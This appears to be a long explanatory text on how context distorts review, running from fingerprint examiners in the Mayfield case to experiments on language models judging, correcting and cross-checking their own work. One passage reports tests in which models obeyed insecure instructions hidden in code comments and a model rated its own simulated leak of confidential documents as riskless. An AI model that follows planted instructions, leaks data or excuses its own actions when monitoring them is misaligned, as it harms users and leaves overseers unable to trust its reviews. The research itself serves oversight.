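Examiners object, with reason, that they can't work without knowing anything about a case. How a print looks depends on the surface that held it, the pressure of the finger, and the chemicals used to reveal it. On the day Green made his match, Wieners asked Spain for the original bag, the type of surface and the processing method. Spain identified the surface and the method within a week, but the FBI's counterterrorism division apparently never passed this information on to the laboratory. When Meagher examined the print in May, he found differences from both men's fingerprints that he could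 not explain. Partly because he still lacked the information from Spain, he declared the print useless for identification. The print was Daoud's, as Meagher concluded in June.

By mid-April the examiners also knew about Mayfield's religion and his former client, which was information they did not need. Wieners conceded that if the match had been with someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American television advertisements, they might have taken the Spanish doubts more seriously and found the mistake.

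The usual answer to the objection is to give examiners whatever affects how a trace looks and withhold whatever bears only on whether the suspect is guilty. Under this rule, examiners shouldn't hear about a confession, even if it is true and would make their verdict more accurate. Suppose an examiner can't decide about a blurred print, hears that the suspect has confessed, and calls it a match. The court will then count the confession and the match as two separate pieces of evidence, even though the match depends on the confession and both will be wrong if the confession is false.

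Some information is both necessary and biasing, so a rule that excludes only irrelevant information can't prevent the bias it causes. Mayfield's fingerprint is the clearest example. Nobody could have compared the prints without it, yet it distorted Green's reading more than anything he knew about Mayfield. The only safeguard against such information is for the examiner to record a judgement before seeing it.

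## Reviewing the same work in its own conversation and in a fresh one

Researchers can test whether a model's earlier verdict affects its next one by leaving the earlier verdict out of the context. They can also keep it in and change only where it appears, for example in the model's own earlier turn or in a message from the user. Several experiments that compared reviews of the same work in this way give good evidence that models judge work more leniently when it appears to be their own, but much weaker evidence that a fresh session finds more mistakes.

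### When the first answer stays visible

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. Their main test put 2,000 such questions to Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. After each answer, they asked the model for a final choice. In half of the conditions, the conversation still showed the first answer, and in the other half they had replaced it with "xx". They also showed the model advice from an invented second model with an invented accuracy rating. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was blanked out.

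Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent when it could not. With contradicting advice, the figures were 39.2 and 85.0 per cent. With no advice, the model never changed an answer it could see. A larger Gemma model and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, also changed their answers 15 to 25 percentage points less often when they could see them.

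These rates measure how often a model changed its answer, and a change is not necessarily a correction. A model that can't see its first answer may give a different one because its answers are partly random or the prompt has changed slightly. GPT-4o, for example, changed its answer in 35 per cent of cases when it was shown neither its first answer nor any advice.

Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 two-option questions right, about Gemma's rate on this task, and then changes 325 of its answers. Every change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If the changes include all 250 wrong answers, the model ends with 925 right. If they include none, it ends with 425. If it changes right and wrong answers in equal numbers, it still has about 750.

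In one condition, where the model received advice contradicting its first answer, hiding that answer almost certainly made the model less accurate. The model changed its answer more often when it couldn't see it, and the advice was false about three times in four because it opposed the first answer whether that answer was right or wrong. A model that starts with 750 right answers out of 1,000 and changes 850 of the 1,000 must give up at least 600 right ones, so it can end with no more than 400 right.

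Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's confidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence of a given reliability should move a belief. When the first answer was hidden, contradicting advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as the rule prescribes, and agreeing advice about 1.1 times as far. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence by roughly 21 percentage points without any new evidence. If the official in the bus example asks in the same conversation whether the rise wasn't really 24 per cent, seeing its earlier answer of 34 makes the model less likely to change it, while the objection may make the model abandon that answer even if it was right.

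Two further tests help to explain the stubbornness. In the first, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it could always do, but the conversation showed a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when the conversation showed its real answer. It was not just copying what it saw, though it let about a quarter of the false answers stand. In the second test, the researchers returned to the latitude questions and told the model that the visible answer came from another model. It changed the answer about as often as when the answer was hidden (33 and 31 per cent), so the stubbornness apparently depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own.

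### The same error in a different speaker's turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether a model's response to an error depends on who made it, by moving the error between the user's turn and the model's. In the simplest example, a user asks for 1 + 1, and the words "The answer is 3" appear either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply.

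Tsui gave about 2,000 problems to 14 open models that do not reason privately before answering. The table shows their average accuracy. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
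| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. For school mathematics, the averages give 1 − 0.18/0.88, or about 79 per cent. The average over all models and problems was 64.5 per cent, which means that models reached the right answer about 65 per cent less often when the error appeared in their own reply than when a user had made it. This figure is not the share of their own mistakes that models miss.

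The models could fix many of these errors, and Tsui found evidence that the speaker's label made them less likely to do so. In two small models, Tsui measured how internal activity differed between the two versions, then subtracted that difference while the model processed an error in its own reply. In one, Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate on school mathematics from 2 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent when the user made the error.

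Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show speakers correcting their own mistakes. Additional training on about 5,300 examples containing corrections reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent in one model. Models trained to reason at length before answering had little or none. Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent on average without extra training, so a fresh session isn't the only remedy.

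These models, however, only had to continue a reply, not review it, so the experiment measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted. It also used errors from outside the model, many of which the model was able to fix. Tsui tried a harder test with mistakes that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these mistakes into the user's turn, the models got only between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of the problems right. Many of the mistakes that remained may originate in the models' weights.

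### Rating one's own actions

Khullar and colleagues asked models directly for a judgement, mostly about work the models had produced themselves. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three formats. In the same-turn format, the model does the work and rates it in one reply. In the previous-turn format, the work is in the model's last reply and the user then asks for a rating. In the new-context format, a user's message presents the work without implying that the model produced it. Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it.

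In one of the main tests, models wrote patches, small changes to a program, to fix faults reported in public software projects. Running each project's own tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

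The AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the model ranked the failing patch higher in about 1 pair in 100 in a new context. When the patch was presented as the model's own, that rose to about 8 in 100 in the previous-turn format and 11 in the same-turn format.

The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, and no change of threshold can fully correct that. If the model had instead added one point to all its own work, the AUROC would not have changed, since it depends only on the order of the ratings, and a developer could easily have corrected for the bias by requiring a score one point higher.

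The consequences could be serious in security tests. In one test, researchers hid comments in the code, written as if by its maintainers, with instructions to do something insecure. They kept only the cases where the model obeyed, then asked it whether to approve the patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office where a model could email confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own act. Reversals in the other direction, where the model rated its own leak as riskier, were five to ten times less common.

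Telling the model who wrote the work had little effect. When a user's message contained an insecure patch, adding that the model or another model had written it typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that naming another model as the source removed the bias. But they were testing whether a statement could remove the bias, while Khullar and colleagues were testing whether one could create it. Perhaps a model discounts a claim that it wrote something but accepts being told that an answer isn't its own.

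Khullar and colleagues varied how much private reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, but this didn't consistently change the bias either. This differs from Tsui's result for reasoning models, though the tasks were also different. Reasoning may help a model notice an error as it writes without making it judge its finished work more strictly.

The bias was much weaker when models judged other models' work, even in a conversation that presented the work as their own. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 in this way, the AUROC was 0.99. This makes it unlikely that the wording of the new-context request caused the harsher ratings, since it should also have affected ratings of other models' patches. Developers often test reviewers on a fixed set of examples that someone else produced, where this bias would hardly show. They might then approve a reviewer that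 performs worse when it judges its own output.

The effect appeared in every model but not on every task. When models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven of the ten were harsher on average if the essay appeared as their own, but some models underrated the risk of computer actions they had not produced. The conversations were also short, so we don't know how the bias develops over hours of work by an agent, or what happens to it when software replaces the early part of a conversation with a summary.

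### Finding the faults

The official would learn from a low rating that something in the bus report is wrong, but not which figure. Song tested whether a fresh session is better at finding the errors themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, ten each of program code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, one function for counting business days included Saturday, and one script credited a technical standard to the wrong company. The same model reviewed every piece three times in each of four conditions.

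Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If a reviewer reports four faults and two of them are among the five planted errors, precision is 50 per cent, recall is 40 per cent, and F1 is 44 per cent. F1 is low if either component is low, so a reviewer can't score well by reporting everything or by reporting only one fault that is certain to be real.

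The table gives the corrected results. Song averaged the F1 scores of the individual reviews, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the two before it.

| Session | What the reviewer read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same, first review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
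| Same, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The original version, from March 2026, gave an F1 of 24.6 per cent for a single review in the same session and reported that a fresh review given only the work beat all three alternatives. Song later audited the records before reusing the reviews in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which also tested reviewers from other companies. In one of the three same-session runs, 92 per cent of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them, and so excluded the run. This raised the average F1 to 27.1 per cent, which implies that the excluded run had scored only about 20.

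The remaining gap of 1.5 percentage points could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26). The original significance tests also used only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh reviewer found 56 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. In the corrected paper, Song no longer claims that the fresh reviewer has a general advantage over a single review in the same session, or over a fresh review that includes the request.

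A review in a fresh session still did better than a second review in the same session, at 28.6 against 21.7 per cent. The same-session review, done with the first review in view, had lower precision and recall than a single review. Song now concludes only that someone who wants a second review should get it in a fresh session.

After the correction, a single review in the same session has slightly higher recall than a fresh one. The two kinds of review also found much the same errors. When Song paired a fresh review with one from the same session, both had found about 60 per cent of the errors that either had found. The overlap was 52 per cent for two fresh reviews and 62 per cent for two reviews in the same session, so changing the session made no clear difference to which errors the model noticed. These findings don't support the explanation Song gave before the correction, that the earlier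 conversation led the model to defend its work. If it had, fresh reviews should have found errors that reviews in the same session overlooked.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. A program matched each reported fault to a planted error by its location, keywords and type. A report could count as a match if it pointed to the right line but described a different problem, and a report of a real fault that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. Many of the fresh reviews were in English, but the program compared their keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have given these reviews too little credit. But working in English may also have helped the model reason, and Song can't tell which effect was larger.

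### Why the results differ in strength

In the experiments that found large effects, models made a choice, gave a rating or continued their own reply. Song's reviewers listed faults instead. A model that has detected a weakness in a patch might rate the patch 4 or 8 depending on how lenient it is. But it can list only the weaknesses it detects, and in each of Song's four conditions reviewers missed more than 70 per cent of the planted errors on average. Leniency can affect a list only through detected faults that the model leaves out, and there may be few of those.

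The benefit of a review also depends on how much the writer has already checked. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), telling each model to review its own draft helped OpenAI's Codex but not Claude. The paper suggests that Claude, working at high reasoning effort, may already have caught most of what a reviewer could find by reading the code.

The studies also differ in where the errors came from. Kumaran and colleagues' models reconsidered answers they had given, and in the patch tests Khullar and colleagues' models rated patches they had written. According to Song's logs, the model that wrote the pieces inserted the errors later, in separate sessions, so the conversation that produced a piece would contain no reasoning that led to the errors. In the bus example, by contrast, the conversation contains the model's account of how it reached 34 per cent. If someone had changed a correct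 24 to 34 after the model finished, nothing in the conversation would support the false figure.

Song's planted errors therefore resemble another model's work, on which Khullar and colleagues found little bias, so the experiment may underestimate how much isolation helps with natural errors. Tsui's results with small models suggest the opposite, because the models corrected few of their own mistakes even when the mistakes seemed to come from a user. The conversation and the model's weights may both support natural errors more than planted ones, and isolation removes only the conversation's support.

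Song's main comparison also changed both the session and the information given to the reviewer. The reviewer in the same session could see the user's request, but the fresh reviewer received only the work. A fresh session can therefore remove useful evidence as well as bias. When Song gave a fresh reviewer the request too, its F1 was 23.8 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for a single review in the same session. This comparison comes closer to changing only the session, but the reviewer in the same session still saw more of the conversation, and Song did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

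Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured how much the missing information matters, using 47 software design documents with planted defects. Every reviewer worked in a fresh session, but some also received the conversation in which a developer had supposedly agreed the design. In one document, an agreed limit of 60 seconds had become five minutes, an error that reviewers could recognise only by reading the conversation. The same document gave the length of a twelve-entry list as ten, which any reviewer could check.

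Reviewers with the conversation found 87.5 per cent of the defects visible in the document itself, and those without it found 88.4 per cent. Farrag had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 15 percentage points as unimportant, and the data rule out any larger than about 4.5. When the document had dropped an agreed decision, access to the conversation raised detection from 62.4 to 94.8 per cent. When the document contradicted something recorded only in the conversation, access raised detection from 0.2 to 98.3 per cent. The 0.2 per cent figure was largely a result of the study's design, because Farrag had excluded contradictions that test reviewers could find from the document alone.

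In this experiment, reading the conversation had large benefits and almost no drawbacks. But the conversations were scripts that recorded the correct decisions, whereas the conversation about the bus report includes arguments for a wrong number. The reviewers also had not written the designs. Their instructions presented the conversation as their own earlier exchange, but Khullar and colleagues found that merely telling a model it wrote something has little effect. Farrag notes that measuring the effect of authorship would require a comparison with reviewers that continue the session in which they wrote the design.

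### An experiment that would separate the causes

If the official pastes only the finished bus report into a new chat, the report moves from the model's own turn to a user's message, the request and the spreadsheet are no longer in the conversation, and the model's earlier reasoning is missing too. Any of these three changes could make the review better or worse.

Song proposes an experiment that varies the context, the writer and the reviewer independently. Researchers could split the context into what the reviewer reads and where it appears, and vary each separately. The table shows the six combinations and roughly where existing experiments fit.

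| What the reviewer reads | In the model's own earlier turns | In a message from the user |
|---|---|---|
| The work only | None of these experiments | Song's fresh review |
| The request, the source material and the work | Khullar and colleagues' previous-turn rating | Khullar and colleagues' new-context rating |
| The whole conversation | Song's review in the same session | Farrag's reviewer with the conversation |

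Comparing the columns within a row would isolate the effect of apparent authorship, because the reviewer reads the same words in both. Comparing the rows within a column would show how much the request and the source material help the reviewer, and whether adding the reasoning then helps or misleads it. Song compared the bottom left of the table with the top right, so apparent authorship and the material the reviewer saw changed together.

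The work should contain both planted mistakes and mistakes the model made itself, with the latter confirmed by tests or experts. Each reviewer would list the faults and then give a rating, to show whether models that rate their own work generously also overlook more of its faults. Half of the pieces could come from another model, to check whether any leniency depends on who wrote the work. All reviews should be in one language, and the people scoring them shouldn't know which condition each came from.

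Every combination would also need many runs. Song's fresh reviewer found 56 errors in one run and 29 in another run of the same condition, a much larger difference than the average gap between any two conditions.

The result would affect what an overseer should pass to a fresh session. If the model misses faults mainly because the work appears to be its own, the official can paste the entire conversation into a new chat as a document and lose no information. If the reasoning also misleads the reviewer, the official should send the request, the spreadsheet and the report but leave the reasoning out. If neither makes much difference to the faults found, the model probably can't recognise the remaining errors in any conversation, and the official will need other evidence.

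## Answering the question again without the first answer

Even in a fresh session, a reviewer has to read the work, including its mistakes. An overseer can avoid this by having the underlying question answered again without showing the first answer. The main argument for doing so is that a language model generates each word to fit the text before it, so a mistake in that text tends to lead to others.

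### How one mistake leads to another

When researchers asked GPT-4 in 2023 whether 9677 is a prime number, it said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named this effect snowballing, meaning that a model makes an early mistake and then defends it with false claims that it can recognise as false in a separate session.

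Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, the universities US senators had attended, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. To justify a wrong answer, a model would have to invent a factor, a senator or a flight. ChatGPT answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 17 per cent. They then asked each model about its own invented claims in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of them as false and GPT-4 87 per cent. A later version of the paper (2024) added Llama 2 70B, which recognised 94 per cent.

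The models nearly always began their answers with "yes" or "no". A model does too little computation per word to test whether a large number is prime, so its first word was partly a guess, and the explanation then had to fit it. Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. But in about 95 per cent of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning included a claim it could recognise as false.

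The second stage tested only false claims, so the 67 and 87 per cent figures measure recall but not precision. A model that answered "no" to every question about factors would have scored 100 per cent on the prime numbers.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern in the long factual answers of newer open models running without private reasoning. A checker with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. In the smallest model of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, 74 per cent of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 80 per cent of those that followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. In a model about 13 times as large, which was more accurate, the rates were 29 and about 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.71.

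False claims could also cluster because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti partly dealt with this by looking only at answers with both kinds of claim, and the effect remained. But a single answer can also have easy and hard passages, so planting the mistakes is a cleaner test.

### Errors planted in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired each of a set of five-letter words with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small and medium-sized models in the first test, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

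To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model made the right change to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so lower accuracy meant new mistakes, not just old ones carried forward.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the conversation had become long. Models with more than 200 billion weights hardly had this problem. But the more errors the researchers planted, the less accurate the models became, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely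 to continue with another mistake.

Limiting Gemma 3 12B to the most recent turns kept it accurate for longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the greater the benefit. This worked because the task needs only the list, the last total and the next word, whereas other tasks may depend on earlier turns. Asking models to recheck their previous total at every turn helped less. The Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and the Qwen3 models that reason privately hardly improved.

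Those reasoning models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step did not protect them in the same way. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning models' private reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. A reasoning model may therefore get some of the benefit of isolation without leaving the conversation, at least when it works out a new answer. But private reasoning did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias when the models tested by Khullar and colleagues rated finished work.

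A planted mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records without private reasoning and number each one. About 100 records in, Serval added 10 to the number in the model's latest answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would have marked these later steps as correct, since the model still added one each time. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. Supplying the right figure can work as well as removing the wrong one, but only if the overseer already knows the right figure.

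Mistakes also become harder to find as later text builds on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* describes a test with 346 false statements planted at the start of a financial analysis that four AI agents carried out in sequence. GPT-4o detected 72 per cent of them after the first stage but only 51 per cent after the fourth, when raw figures had turned into calculations, prose and approved conclusions. Similarly, the 34 per cent in the bus report might become "a large increase" in the summary and then a recommendation to extend the new timetable, and someone who saw only the recommendation would have no percentage to recalculate.

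### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) turns the idea of asking separately into a procedure for one model to check its own draft. The model writes a draft, plans questions to test the facts in it, answers them, and revises the draft using the answers.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model plans a question about each politician's birthplace, then answers Chicago for Clinton, New York for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. The revised list keeps only Trump from these three.

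The researchers varied what the prompt contained when the model answered the questions. In the joint version, the model planned and answered the questions in one prompt that included the draft. In the two-step version, it answered them together in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, each question had its own prompt, which contained neither the draft nor the other answers. The table gives the results for Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta.

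| Task | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace (precision) | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories (precision) | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Questions with several answers (F1) | 39% | 46% | not tested | 48% |
| Biographies (score for supported facts) | 56% | 61% | not tested | 64% |

Hiding the draft improved the result on all four tasks, by 2 to 7 percentage points over the joint version. On three of them, though, the joint version had achieved more than half of the total gain, so much of the benefit came from asking specific questions, even with the draft in view. The two list tasks had only 55 and 56 questions, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

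On the first task, the two-step version was more precise but also lost some right names. The average number of wrong names per list fell by about three-quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, while the average number of right names fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that only about 17 per cent of the names in the original lists were right, while the model answered about 70 per cent of the individual questions correctly. This suggests that the model knew more than its lists showed, but naming politicians born in a given city is also harder than recalling where a particular politician was born. Comparing the joint and factored versions is a fairer test of isolation, because in both the model answers questions about its draft.

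On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version also had higher precision with open questions (22 per cent) than with yes-or-no questions (19 per cent). The researchers noticed in examples from ChatGPT that it tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question, whether or not it was true. Asking "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" instead of "Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?" keeps the draft's claim out of the context.

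An independent answer is useful only if the model detects that it conflicts with the draft. For the biographies, the researchers added a separate prompt to compare each answer with the draft. This raised the score from 64 to 71 per cent, about the same gain as the factored procedure had made over the draft. A long report therefore needs a person or another prompt to match each answer to any sentence it contradicts.

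### Later results

Newer models have not always benefited. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a test of Chain-of-Verification on four models that had to supply facts about molecules and crystals from memory. The error rate fell from 21.7 to 18.8 per cent for molecular formulas but rose from 5.8 to 6.0 per cent for crystal symmetry. For a compound's formation energy, it fell from 31.3 to 29.5 per cent after correcting for minus signs that the scoring program had misread. The changes were probably small partly because many of the errors come from the models' weights. Dhuliawala and colleagues had expected the model's knowledge to limit the method, and suggested adding a search tool.

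Other work tries to train models to check their own answers. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, VeriFY. To make a training example, a model first answers a trivia question. A stronger model then writes a related question to test that answer, and the first model answers it without seeing what it said before. Given this second question and its answer, the first model answers the original question again. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question are consistent. The training example ends with an answer if they are and with a refusal to answer if they are not.

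The researchers then trained the model on these examples. The examples still included false answers for the model to react to, but the most successful versions of the training did not reward it for reproducing them. Across eight small and medium-sized models, one of these versions reduced wrong answers to trivia questions by between a third and three-quarters, and correct answers by 1 to 6 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from 22 to 10 per cent wrong and from 77 to 75 per cent right. It now declined to answer most of the other questions, so the training mainly taught it when to decline rather than how to find the right answer.

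Once trained, the model writes the whole sequence in one context, so its first answer is visible when it answers the test question. The test question was answered in isolation only when the training examples were made. Altinisik and colleagues compared different kinds of test question and different sources of examples, but they didn't test examples made with the first answer visible throughout. We therefore can't tell how much the independent answers contributed to the improvement.

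### Comparing repeated answers

An overseer with no particular claim to test can ask the same question in several fresh sessions and see whether the answers vary. Two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure variation in meaning rather than wording.

Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* illustrates the method with four answers to a question about the Eiffel Tower. Three of them put it in Paris, in different words, and one puts it in Rome. A second model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, here one group of three and one of one. Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, a simple version of the formula is:

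entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

For shares of 0.75 and 0.25, this gives 0.56. It would be 0 if all four answers meant the same thing and 1.39 if each meant something different. A high value is a sign that the model's answer depends partly on chance, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, false answers that are arbitrary and so tend to change from one attempt to the next. It cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected wrong answers from several open models, asked for 15 more answers to each question, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

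On science questions, semantic entropy separated Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from its self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The definition nearly guarantees this, because an error counts as self-consistent only if its entropy is close to zero, whereas some right answers vary. More importantly, as models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, varying errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

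Snowballing also makes errors harder to detect by comparing repeated answers. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy for the unsupported claims in long answers. It was about 30 per cent lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. Once a model makes a false statement, it seems to continue with little variation. An overseer using repeated answers should therefore ask about each claim without the text before it.

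Private reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. Each model answered every question eight times, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question would match. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten combinations of model and question set, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30 to 49 per cent. A comparison limited to problems that the model repeatedly got wrong in both modes gave almost the same result.

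Reasoning also made errors less common. Averaged over the ten combinations, the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. In the agreement formula, reasoning seems to increase both *p*, the chance of a right answer, and *c*, the chance that a second answer repeats the first. On the mathematics set where Althoubi measured the net benefit, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Taking the most common of eight answers recovered about a quarter of the accuracy a single answer had missed, whether or not the models reasoned.

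Together with Sinha and colleagues' results, this suggests that a fresh session may help reasoning models less than it helped the older models in the snowballing study. Reasoning already prevents some of the mistakes that a bad history causes, so the remaining errors are more likely to recur in a new session.

### One model questioning another

Repeating a question can't expose an error that a model makes every time, but asking about the claim's consequences might. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one model cross-examine another. The examiner writes questions about a claim, the other model answers them, and the examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before deciding whether the claim is correct. In one example, the claim is that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. The questioned model says that beards were not common among emperors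 and that no known record shows Augustus with one, and the examiner rejects the claim.

When ChatGPT acted as both examiner and examinee on a set of trivia questions, the examiner found 72 per cent of the false claims, with a precision of 83 per cent. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure had similar precision but found only 18 per cent. Running the examination three times and taking the majority verdict found 81 per cent.

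ChatGPT's answers to these questions were wrong about 23 per cent of the time, so the results imply that the examiner rejected roughly 4 per cent of the true claims. If only 5 per cent of claims had been false, fewer than half of the same examiner's rejections would have been correct.

Cohen and colleagues also tested false claims that the models had produced on request. As examiner, ChatGPT rejected 98 per cent of these on the trivia questions, compared with 72 per cent of its own mistakes, and invented falsehoods were easier to catch on the other three question sets too. Some of the invented claims were absurd, such as one that the French village of Fontenay is in Antarctica. A test with planted errors can therefore overstate how well a checker catches a model's real mistakes.

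The questioned model's prompts include the claim and its answers from earlier rounds, and its instructions are to answer questions "regarding your claim". It therefore isn't isolated and can fit each new answer to the previous ones, unlike the separately questioned copies in OpenAI's version of debate. Cohen and colleagues read a sample of 96 examinations. In about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the questioned model had given at least one false answer. They suggest that the model may hold many false beliefs that are consistent with one another.

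One of these claims was that an octahedron has eight corners. Under questioning, the model repeated this and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each, so the model's answers described a cube. Because the false answers were consistent with each other, the examiner could not find a contradiction by comparing them. The model may have confused the two shapes from the start, or it may have added the detail about edges to fit the earlier claim, which was still in its context. Asking in a fresh session how many edges meet at each corner of an octahedron would help show which happened. If the answer were four, the earlier claim had probably caused the mistake about edges, and the official checking such a report would have the contradiction the examiner missed.

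## Conformity and shared errors among several AI models

An overseer who uses several models to check a claim can let them see each other's answers or keep them apart. Contact lets one model correct another, but it also spreads mistakes, as it does among human witnesses. Keeping the models apart stops mistakes from spreading between them, but their answers are still not independent, because models make many of the same mistakes even without contact.

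### How often models follow a wrong group

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open models each question twice. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading answers that the researchers had written and attributed to its peers. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one.

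| What the peers say | Broad multiple choice | Hard science multiple choice | Free-form facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A majority is wrong, one peer is right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four give it and say they are certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four give it with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

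Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. But even when models had kept a correct answer against one wrong peer, a unanimous group overturned it 15 per cent of the time on the broad questions and 34 per cent on the science ones. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones, but knowledge did matter, and models changed their answers least in the subjects where they were most accurate.

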